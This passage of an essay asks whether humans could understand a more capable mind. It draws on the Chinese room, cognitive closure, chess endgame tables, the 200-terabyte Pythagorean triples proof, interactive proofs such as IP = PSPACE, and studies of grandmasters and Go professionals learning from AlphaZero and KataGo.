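Computer scientists have proved that for some problems every program needs a large number of steps, so irreducible computations exist. But it is hard to show that a particular natural process is irreducible, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there isn't one.

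Wolfram's idea limits what anyone can predict, but it also supports the view that minds are equals. If a process has no shortcut, a superhuman mind also has to go through every step, and its only advantage is speed. It would not necessarily learn more from doing so. If Rule 30 is irreducible, the only explanation anyone can give for why a distant cell is 1 may be that the rule produces that value.

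### Running a program without understanding it

In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle described the best-known case of someone running a program without understanding it. In his summary, quoted in *Verbal parity*, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man sends out correct answers by following the book, although he doesn't understand any Chinese.

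Searle argued against the claim that a suitably programmed computer would understand what it was doing. *Building the Chinese Room* restates his argument simply. Computers follow written rules, and a person following good enough rules could seem to understand a language they didn't know. So a computer that follows rules and seems to understand may not understand anything.

The most common objection, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, book and symbols understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a brain can understand Chinese although none of its neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the systems reply think his head would then contain two minds, one of which understood Chinese.

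Both sides of this dispute agree that the man who follows the instructions doesn't understand Chinese. They disagree only about whether anything else does, so the dispute doesn't affect the argument that a person can simulate something without understanding it. The writer Gwern Branwen uses the example to object to the word "we" in Egan's claim, arguing that if a person spent billions of years simulating a superintelligence on paper, any understanding that resulted would belong to the simulation and not to the person.

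Egan could answer that Searle's man makes no attempt to learn Chinese. Someone who had an alien's whole mind written out in notebooks could experiment on it by changing one word in a question to see how the answer changed, repeating the same thought many times, or asking the simulated alien for a simpler explanation. This would be a good way to study the alien, but universality doesn't guarantee that it would work. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. Having the alien's program would therefore not guarantee even a superhuman reader an answer to every question about its behaviour.

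People who begin by following rules blindly sometimes come to understand them. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that during the Second World War, technicians at Los Alamos ran calculations for the atomic bomb without knowing what they were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them the purpose, they devised better methods and solved nine problems in three months. The technicians could already carry out every step, but they had lacked an explanation.

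A puzzle that Yudkowsky mentions in *Complex Novelty* shows how much an explanation can add to a correct answer. As a boy he spent months trying to solve a Rubik's Cube, only to discover that someone had taken it apart and reassembled it in an impossible position. Suppose that such a cube looks solved except that two edge pieces have changed places. To prove that no series of turns can repair it, a person could list all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions that a solved cube can reach and find that this one isn't among them. At one position a second, this would take 1.4 trillion years. A person who understands the cube can prove it in a minute by considering whether the number of swaps is odd or even:

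1. A quarter turn moves four corners around in a ring, and does the same to four edges.
2. Moving four pieces around a ring takes three swaps, so each turn makes an odd number of swaps among the corners and an odd number among the edges.
3. After any series of turns, the two totals are therefore either both odd or both even.
4. Repairing the cube takes one swap among the edges and none among the corners, which is one odd total and one even.

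Both methods show that the repair is impossible, but only the second shows why. It also applies to any other cube with a single swapped pair. The person who made the list could look up another cube's position, but wouldn't see what the impossible positions had in common.

Yudkowsky notes that some insights depend on earlier ones. For example, someone who has solved the Rubik's Cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such moves. This fits Egan's view, because a patient student can learn the earlier insights first. Egan disagrees with Yudkowsky's further claim that some insights require a larger or better-designed brain.

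### The chimpanzee and the universal machine

In a 2011 online discussion of Egan's interview, Yudkowsky argued that someone could train a chimpanzee to operate a universal machine. With unlimited time and paper, the chimpanzee could then simulate a human brain, but an enormous gap would remain between its abilities and ours. He added that some people could learn to operate such a machine but could never learn linear algebra. If being able to run any program were enough for understanding, the chimpanzee's abilities should match ours, and those people should be able to learn linear algebra.

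Chimpanzees could carry out a long computation reliably even though they make mistakes. A chimpanzee that got one step in a thousand wrong would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand steps correctly. But if three chimpanzees did each step independently and a trainer accepted the majority's answer, the error rate would fall to about three in a million per step, and more chimpanzees could reduce it further. People also deal with their mistakes by checking each other's work.

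Deutsch's distinction provides a better reply. The trained chimpanzee would be a universal computer but not a universal explainer, because it would never write a program of its own or wonder what the symbols meant. On this view, humans have crossed a second threshold that chimpanzees haven't. This reply is consistent, but the theory of computation can then no longer support the conclusion that humans can explain everything. The evidence for that has to come from what humans have explained so far.

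Readers of Egan's interview raised two related objections. One noted that two chess programs can run on the same computer even though one is rated about 400 points higher. The computer's ability to run any program doesn't make the weaker one play better. Similarly, a person with a notebook could run any program, but they think with the one that evolution and education have produced, and they can't replace it as easily as a computer's software.

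The other reader argued that understanding a complex relationship requires modelling many of its parts at once. A notebook can store all the parts, but a person can consider only about four of them at a time. Egan could reply that experts learn to combine many parts into one, though nobody knows whether this is possible for every subject.

### Limits in kind

Wolpert thinks human minds may lack whole kinds of thought, partly because thinking uses so much energy. Gram for gram, only the heart and liver use as much energy as the brain. High intelligence has also been extremely rare in the history of life, so he suggests that in evolutionary terms "it is stupid to be smart". He therefore expects natural selection to have given us little more intelligence than our ancestors needed to survive on the savanna. On this argument, we lack any ability that neither helped them survive nor came as a by-product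 of one that did, even if a complete science requires it.

That conclusion assumes that such an ability exists, which is the point at issue. In *The end of science*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) imagine alien anthropologists using similar reasoning after studying human brains 40,000 years ago. Because these brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects, the aliens predicted that humans would never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since then.

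Wolpert could reply that modern physics is a small advance compared with what remains to be learned. He suggests that the gap between a hunter's knowledge and ours may be a "small divot" rather than a chasm. Culture and technology have greatly increased the abilities we started with, but he doubts that they have given us wholly new ones.

He also offers a statistical argument that he admits is crude. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none of them could fully understand nature. According to Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, if something has happened in all n cases so far, the probability that it will happen in the next case is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a billion species, the chance that humans are an exception would be about one in a billion. But none of those species could do algebra either, so by the same rule it would be just as unlikely that humans can.

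Wolpert's more original argument is about language. Human mathematics, like human speech, consists of finite strings of symbols. Mathematicians use finite strings to define and reason about even infinite objects. Wolpert finds it suspicious that a system that developed for talking around a campfire should be exactly what is needed to describe all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only through scent trails might think its theory was complete.

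This argument matters less for behaviour that an observer can record, because any record is a finite string. Finite mathematics can therefore describe the record, although it might not be able to express the best explanation of it.

Wolpert's deepest worry is that there may be ideas we can't even look for. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't answer questions about physics and has no concept of a question. We might lack something equally basic, and if so we couldn't give an example of it. Wolpert recognises that his own essay, because it is a finite string of symbols, may also leave out something that would refute it. He doesn't think this is a reason to reject his argument, just as mathematicians still trust their theorems even though Gödel showed that they can't prove their axioms consistent from those axioms alone. But the possibility that we lack something nobody can describe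 is not evidence that humans have reached a limit.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans can't solve certain problems, including free will and how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to a grasp of it. He believes these problems have ordinary scientific answers, so cognitive closure would be an example of the natural barrier that Deutsch's dilemma leaves out.

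McGinn conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding laws that connect the elements. He thinks consciousness can't be understood this way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that every finite mind, human or alien, has a built-in structure, so there are bound to be thoughts it isn't equipped to think.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that McGinn would have to show an obstacle that comes from the mind itself, holds in principle, and makes a true theory completely inaccessible. Our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe doesn't qualify, because any creature in our position would have the same problem. Our inability to predict truly random events doesn't qualify either. By this standard, a record of coin flips would not show that humans are cognitively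 closed to anything.

They argue that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory of something with being unable to grasp that theory intuitively. His evidence concerns the second failure, as when he calls the link between mind and brain "numbingly difficult to make sense of", but he draws a conclusion about the first. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, even if nobody can imagine a particle being in two places at once.

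Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Sliding a square at right angles to itself produces a cube, which has twice as many corners as the square, or 8. The cube has 12 edges: 4 from the square's starting position, 4 from its final position and 4 that its corners trace out. Sliding a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract, which has twice as many corners again, or 16, and 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. These sums are easy, but few people, if any, can picture a tesseract.

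This distinction is a good answer to McGinn, but it also helps Egan's critics. Someone who can use a correct theory without grasping it somewhat resembles the man in Searle's room, who gives correct answers by following rules. Vlerick and Boudry accept that people could be in this position permanently, and think this would not prevent scientific knowledge. But people could then represent an alien's thinking accurately on paper without any of them understanding it as the alien does.

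The comparison with the room is limited, because physicists know which measurements their symbols refer to, while the man in the room doesn't know what his mean. An intuitive grasp can also develop with practice. Boudry and colleagues note that experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before they have calculated it. They also quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that people once found it just as absurd that the Earth moves or that microscopic organisms can kill.

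For these reasons, Boudry and colleagues expect the limits of human knowledge to resemble a swamp more than a wall. Progress would take more and more effort, with no definite point at which it became impossible. In practice, the growing effort could stop progress just as completely. If each advance took twice as much work as the one before, forty advances would increase the work about a trillionfold.

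They add that mysterians, their name for people who share McGinn's view, focus too much on isolated brains. They argue that probably no single scientist understands everything involved in discovering the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. This is the systems reply applied to science, and it again raises Branwen's question about who "we" are. Humanity might understand an alien in this collective sense even if no individual did.

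In a 1991 review that Vlerick and Boudry quote, Dennett instead criticised McGinn for declaring a limit to human powers without looking at the concepts that new technology had made available. In a later book, Dennett argued that anyone who states a supposedly unanswerable question has already made it a topic of research. This argument is a fair reply to McGinn, whose questions are easy to state, but not to Wolpert, who is concerned with questions that we can't formulate.

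Boudry and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is on the mysterians, who would have to show that no combination of tools could ever help. Nobody can show this about tools that don't exist yet. But an optimist who claims that humans can understand everything would similarly have to show that some combination will always be enough.

### A threshold or an open ladder

Egan believes in a threshold above which minds differ only in resources such as speed and memory. Yudkowsky believes in something more like a series of levels with no highest one. He offers the Busy Beaver problem as a loose analogy. The problem is to find the most steps a Turing machine with N states can take on a blank tape before it stops. For machines with two symbols, the answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The answer for five is 47,176,870, which mathematicians proved only in 2024.

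No program can compute the whole series, because it could then determine whether any given machine ever stops, which no program can do. Yudkowsky suggests that this resembles an endless supply of insights that can't be reduced to earlier ones, though he calls the argument inconclusive. The argument supports the idea that there will always be more to understand, but it doesn't show that higher kinds of mind exist, since no mind that works like a program could compute the whole series either.

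History provides one argument that there are levels of intelligence above ours. Humans built civilisations soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to, so we may be close to the minimum intelligence required. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that minimum were also the highest level there is. However, computers reach their highest level at a low threshold. A machine with a few dozen rules can be universal, and nothing we know how to build can compute anything that it can't. If understanding had a similar threshold, the coincidence would be no surprise, but our species is the only known example, and it fits both views.

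In computing, a theorem establishes that the threshold exists, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. The equivalent for understanding would be a proof that any explanation one mind can grasp can be translated into one that another can grasp. Nobody has such a proof, or even an agreed definition of understanding precise enough to allow one. Even if a translation always existed, it might be extremely long. Universality guarantees that an interpreter is finite, but not that a person could learn it in a lifetime. Egan could then be right in principle, even if in practice only other minds could understand some things.

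Teaching could provide some evidence. Suppose a more capable mind makes predictions that people can check, so they know it has understood something, and then tries to explain its methods to them. If there is a threshold and humans are above it, people should keep improving with study until they understand the methods. If there is a ladder, some learners should stop improving at a certain level, however long they study, while learners with different brains go further.

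Researchers could begin by giving students who fail linear algebra far more hours of teaching than usual, and seeing whether they eventually do as well as other students. If some never caught up, this would suggest that there is no threshold or that some people are below it. But poor teaching or boredom might also explain the result, and students who did catch up might still fail at a harder subject. It's also impossible to tell from a student's failure so far whether more time would help, as with a program that hasn't stopped yet.

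Wolpert lists other ways of investigating the question, such as learning to communicate with whales, contacting aliens or connecting devices to our brains. He also expects that within 50 to 100 years we will have biological or artificial successors with much greater abilities, and proposes asking them. If they told us that some things were beyond our understanding, we would struggle to check their answer.

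A brain implant would allow a better test, because someone with one could try to teach what they had learned to former colleagues without one. If the colleagues could learn it slowly using notes, that would support Egan. If they repeatedly failed, despite having been the person's equals before the operation, the most likely explanation would be that understanding it required the larger brain.

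## What tools and more capable explainers add

Tools can extend people's abilities by storing records, searching for rules, checking claims, or re-describing rules in terms a person can use. Storing and searching mostly improve detection and prediction, while checking lets people rely on answers they couldn't have found themselves. Only re-describing is aimed directly at explanation. Chess and Go players have begun to try it by learning from programs that play better than any human.

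### Whether the notebook is part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some tools are literally parts of their users' minds. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

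Even by Clark and Chalmers's standards, Egan's very large notebook would probably not be part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down only what he had already accepted. An alien's program of 10¹² bits would fill about two million books and meet hardly any of these conditions. No reader could find the right page quickly, and nobody would have read and accepted the contents beforehand.

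The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the whole idea, arguing that a mind can constantly depend on a tool without the tool being part of it.

This dispute makes little difference to detection and prediction. A person with a computer is an observer with more memory and time than a person alone, and if the two together forecast the next symbol correctly, it doesn't matter which of them did the work. The dispute matters more for explanation, because a person may get every answer from a machine without being able to say why any of them is right. In this respect it resembles the dispute over Searle's Chinese room.

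Wolpert describes a feedback loop in which tools for thinking speed up technological development, which produces better tools. This loop could keep raising the limits on storage and speed, but whether it also raises the limit on what a person can explain depends on what the tools do.

### Chess positions with every answer stored

Endgame tables in chess are an extreme case of storing and searching. A program builds one by working backwards from the end of the game:

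1. List every arrangement of a few chosen pieces, with either side to move. Mark a position as lost if the player to move is in checkmate.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if the player has a legal move but every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear. All the remaining positions are draws.

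The program also records how many moves the fastest forced win takes. Programmers have completed tables for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, more than 4 × 10¹⁴ in all. In one position, the winner needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. In another, with six pieces, a rook and a knight need 262 moves to beat two knights. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster would understand the moves of such an ending no better than a beginner.

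With these tables, anyone can predict the result of perfect play from any of the positions. But the only reason a table provides for a move is that the alternatives take longer or don't win.

That doesn't prove that no better explanation exists. A program can store the endgame of king and pawn against king in 196,608 entries, because each king can stand on 64 squares, the pawn can stand on 24 if mirror images count as the same, and either side can be next to move. Chess players replace much of this table with a few rules. One rule covers a pawn running towards the far end of the board without help from its king. The player imagines a square on the board with one side stretching from the pawn to the far end. If the enemy king can step into that square on its next move, it will catch the pawn.

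Nobody has found rules like this for the 549-move win. Such rules may exist, or the win may depend on so many particular positions that no short explanation is possible. We can't tell which from the table's Kolmogorov complexity. It is low in either case, because the rules of chess and the four steps above make up a short program that prints the whole table. The difficulty is the amount of calculation the program requires, as with Charles Bennett's deep objects.

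### A proof of 200 terabytes

Mathematics has a similar case. Suppose someone wants to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². The numbers 3, 4 and 5 can't all be red, for example, because 9 + 16 = 25. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether this is possible. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

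There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour those numbers, far too many to try. Instead, a program chose colours for some of the numbers and worked out what followed. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 has to be blue. The program split the problem into a million cases, split each of these further, and found a contradiction in every one. This took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes, and a person reading it at 45 bits a second would need more than a million years.

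Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. The proof isn't random in Kolmogorov's sense, though, because a much shorter program produced it. The part of the code that states the problem has 19 lines. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte list of the cases, from which anyone can regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time.

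The search did provide part of an explanation. Swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so one can fix the colour of a single number in advance. Heule and colleagues found that just over 2,300 of the numbers up to 7,824 then have only one possible colour. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 must be the same colour, while 625 and 7,800 must both be the opposite colour. But 5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so 7,825 cannot be either colour.

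Anyone with a calculator can follow this last step. But the only known reason those four numbers must have those colours is the search itself. Heule and colleagues ask whether a human-readable proof exists, or whether an enormous list of cases is the best there is.

### Checking one step at a time

A separate program can check the proof a few lines at a time, so nobody has to trust the program that found it. Suppose one line is "A or B is red" and another is "A or C is blue". A can't be both colours, so B must be red or C must be blue, and this conclusion becomes a new line. The checking program needs only the two earlier lines to verify it.

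*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a checker that has been formally proved correct. It checked a reconstructed and more detailed version of the colouring proof, which filled 389 terabytes, using at most 67 megabytes of memory. An observer who can't hold a description may therefore still be able to check a claim about it piece by piece. A person who understands how the checker works has good reason to believe the theorem, but still doesn't know why it is true.

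AI systems now write proofs too, some of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can rule out mistakes in the reasoning, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. A checker would accept a correct AI proof whether it was as readable as a good textbook or as opaque as the colouring proof, so mathematicians also have to study the proof to find out whether it contains ideas they can understand and reuse.

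### Questioning a more powerful prover

Checking becomes more powerful if the checker can ask questions. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time questions a prover who has unlimited computing power but may be lying.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a simple interactive proof for graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but they are different graphs because only the hexagon is connected. Large graphs can be much harder to compare. With 100 points there are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to relabel them, and nobody knows a method guaranteed to be efficient for every pair.

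A prover who claims that two graphs differ can convince the verifier as follows:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random, and shows the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which of the two graphs it came from.
3. The verifier compares this answer with the coin.

If the graphs differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover is right only half the time. A false claim survives k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

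By then the verifier is almost certain that the graphs differ but has learned nothing about how they differ, because each correct answer only repeats the result of a coin flip that the verifier already knew.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this method works for exactly the yes-or-no problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. The class of problems for which a prover can convince an efficient verifier whenever the answer is yes, but has only a small chance of doing so when it is no, is called IP, so the theorem is written IP = PSPACE. One problem in this class is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game that always ends by the time the board is full.

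Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan for checking an enormous sum one variable at a time. For example, let f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, and suppose the prover claims that the values of f add up to 9 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the cases for y but leaves x open, and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
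2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, which makes 7x + 1 equal to 36. The prover now sends f(5, y), which is 16y + 10. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4, which makes 16y + 10 equal to 74. Calculating f(5, 4) directly also gives 74, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed that the total was 10 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The prover would then have to send another false formula in step 2, and the direct calculation in step 3 would almost certainly expose it. With 100 variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. The full protocol works with remainders after division by a large prime, so that the verifier can pick its random numbers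 from a finite set.

A person with a computer could use such a protocol to check a superhuman player's claim about a Hex position that no human could analyse. But the claim has to have an exact mathematical form, so the protocol couldn't check whether an alien's intentions are friendly unless someone first defined friendliness precisely. The prover also has to know the answer, and some problems in PSPACE may be too hard for any physical mind to solve.

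### Teaching a program's ideas to grandmasters

People who want an explanation need someone to put the answer in terms they can use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to do this for AlphaZero's chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked, then taught some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

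AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, and the program searches through possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected. They looked for a vector v, a list of weights that uses as few of the network's numbers as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's list for a position in the chosen continuation and z⁻ is its list for the corresponding position in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

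Suppose each position had only three numbers. The chosen continuation leads to (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 4), and the rejected one to (2, 1, 4) and then (3, 2, 1). Only the second number is higher at both steps, so the vector (0, 1, 0) picks out what the chosen plan has more of. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers per position.

Most vectors found this way are useless or represent something players already know, so Schut and colleagues tested each one on a "student", an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if the student did not already know it and examples of it helped the student find the right moves in new positions. The first condition removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors because patterns in AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than patterns in human games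 did.

Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

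Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakens the defence of Black's king, so this seemingly pointless detour lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

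The study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that took both tests without the lesson. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. Schut and colleagues also note that the lesson may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Because the researchers selected concepts that another program could learn, their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

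The scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero's moves. Their comments are better evidence that they could explain the moves. One said a quiet queen move kept out an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared for a later advance. But the lessons were examples without verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues found it hard to name the concepts without oversimplifying them, and admit that it isn't obvious what all the examples of a single concept have in common.

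Chess may be an unusually favourable subject because the program and its students share a board, rules and a goal. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found less overlap in a different network that plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people could learn but haven't named, or calculations that no human concept would capture.

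### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from far more people. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would have played its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. Later programs are stronger. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating at 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. Given that gap, the best human could expect to score about one point in 1,600 games against it.

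In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

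The players could have memorised the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory wouldn't help. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent also improved. By the 21st move, 99 per cent of games no longer matched any sequence in the database, yet moves 21 to 50 improved as well. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's recommendations. The professionals had apparently learned something they could apply to new positions.

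They also became better at inventing moves. Before the superhuman programs appeared, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, they were only 0.09 points worse.

The timing suggests that access to the programs mattered more than watching them win. *Computers and chess masters* reviews research in which the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017, about a year after AlphaGo's victory. It also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) similarly suggests that people improve when they can observe the AI's reasoning. A player with the program can try an alternative move and see how the program would respond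 to it, which a record of AlphaGo's games doesn't allow.

However, according to *Computers and chess masters*, the improvement reached about two percentage points within two years and then stopped, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones. A human limit could explain the plateau, but so could a shortage of good teaching, since the programs show which moves are good but aren't designed to explain why.

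In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how many problems players leave open at once. They treat each connected group of stones and each disputed area as a node in a network. Two nodes have a strong link if an extra stone placed at random tends to change the prospects of both. The "tension" of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many parts of the board depend on one another. If only two of three groups affect each other, with a link strength of 1, the tension is 1. If all three pairs are linked at that strength, it is 2.

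Professional games have had more tension since 2016 than between 2000 and 2015, which brings them closer to the programs' games. But the rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't have started it. High tension alone isn't a sign of skill either, since beginners' games have the most. Their tension comes from stones getting entangled in crowded local fights, whereas modern professionals coordinate play across the whole board.

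The programs still sustain slightly more tension than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that limited working memory leads people to settle weak groups early, before the position becomes too complicated. Their explanation fits Cowan's limit of about four chunks, but it remains a conjecture because they didn't measure any player's memory.

These studies show that people can learn from players far stronger than themselves, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear result. There is much less evidence from other fields. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example so far of machine discoveries shaping how people solve problems.

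### What a more capable observer can pass on

A more capable observer also has limits. After losing to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* adds that AlphaGo Zero beat the same version by 89 games to 11 a few months later. The version that beat Ke Jie was therefore also far from perfect play.

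An observer with more memory and time than we have could find patterns in records that look like noise to us. It could distinguish the output of Nisan's generator from random bits once its memory was somewhat larger than the seed, though a longer seed would make the output look random to it again. Coin flips would still look like noise to it, and Legg's theorem shows that for every predictor there is a sequence that it always predicts wrongly.

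If the observer claims to see a pattern where we see none, we can test the claim with very little memory. The observer predicts the next 100 bits, and we compare the prediction with what follows. A random guess would succeed only once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. The bits have to be new, and the observer mustn't control their source, because otherwise it could recite a stored list of coin flips. Passing the test would show that the record has a pattern and give us reliable predictions, but it wouldn't explain the pattern.

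The observer can help most when a rule is short but hard to find. Suppose it discovers which generator and seed produced a pseudorandom record, and tells us both. We can check this by running the generator with that seed and comparing its output with the whole record, after which we no longer need the observer.

A good teacher can't do the same for a rule that is too long. The 10-billion-bit string constructed earlier has no good model much shorter than 3 billion bits, so nobody could teach one to a person with a billion bits of memory. The observer could still describe the parts of the pattern that matter most to us, or write out the whole model for a computer to run. We could then use the computer to predict the behaviour, as chess players use an endgame table.

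A simplified description also requires trust, because it leaves things out and we can't compare it with a model we can't hold in memory. We could test its predictions on cases we choose, but it might fail in a case we didn't think to try. For claims with an exact mathematical form, interactive proofs would protect us even from a dishonest teacher.

Whether we could understand a long model by studying it in pieces depends on how much the pieces depend on each other. If each depends on only a few others, a person could learn any part of the model and see why that part works, as a mechanic can understand a car's brakes without knowing the engine. If every piece depends on all the others, as in the five-way interactions that Halford's participants could not understand, a person could confirm that each step was correct without seeing why the whole model behaves as it does.
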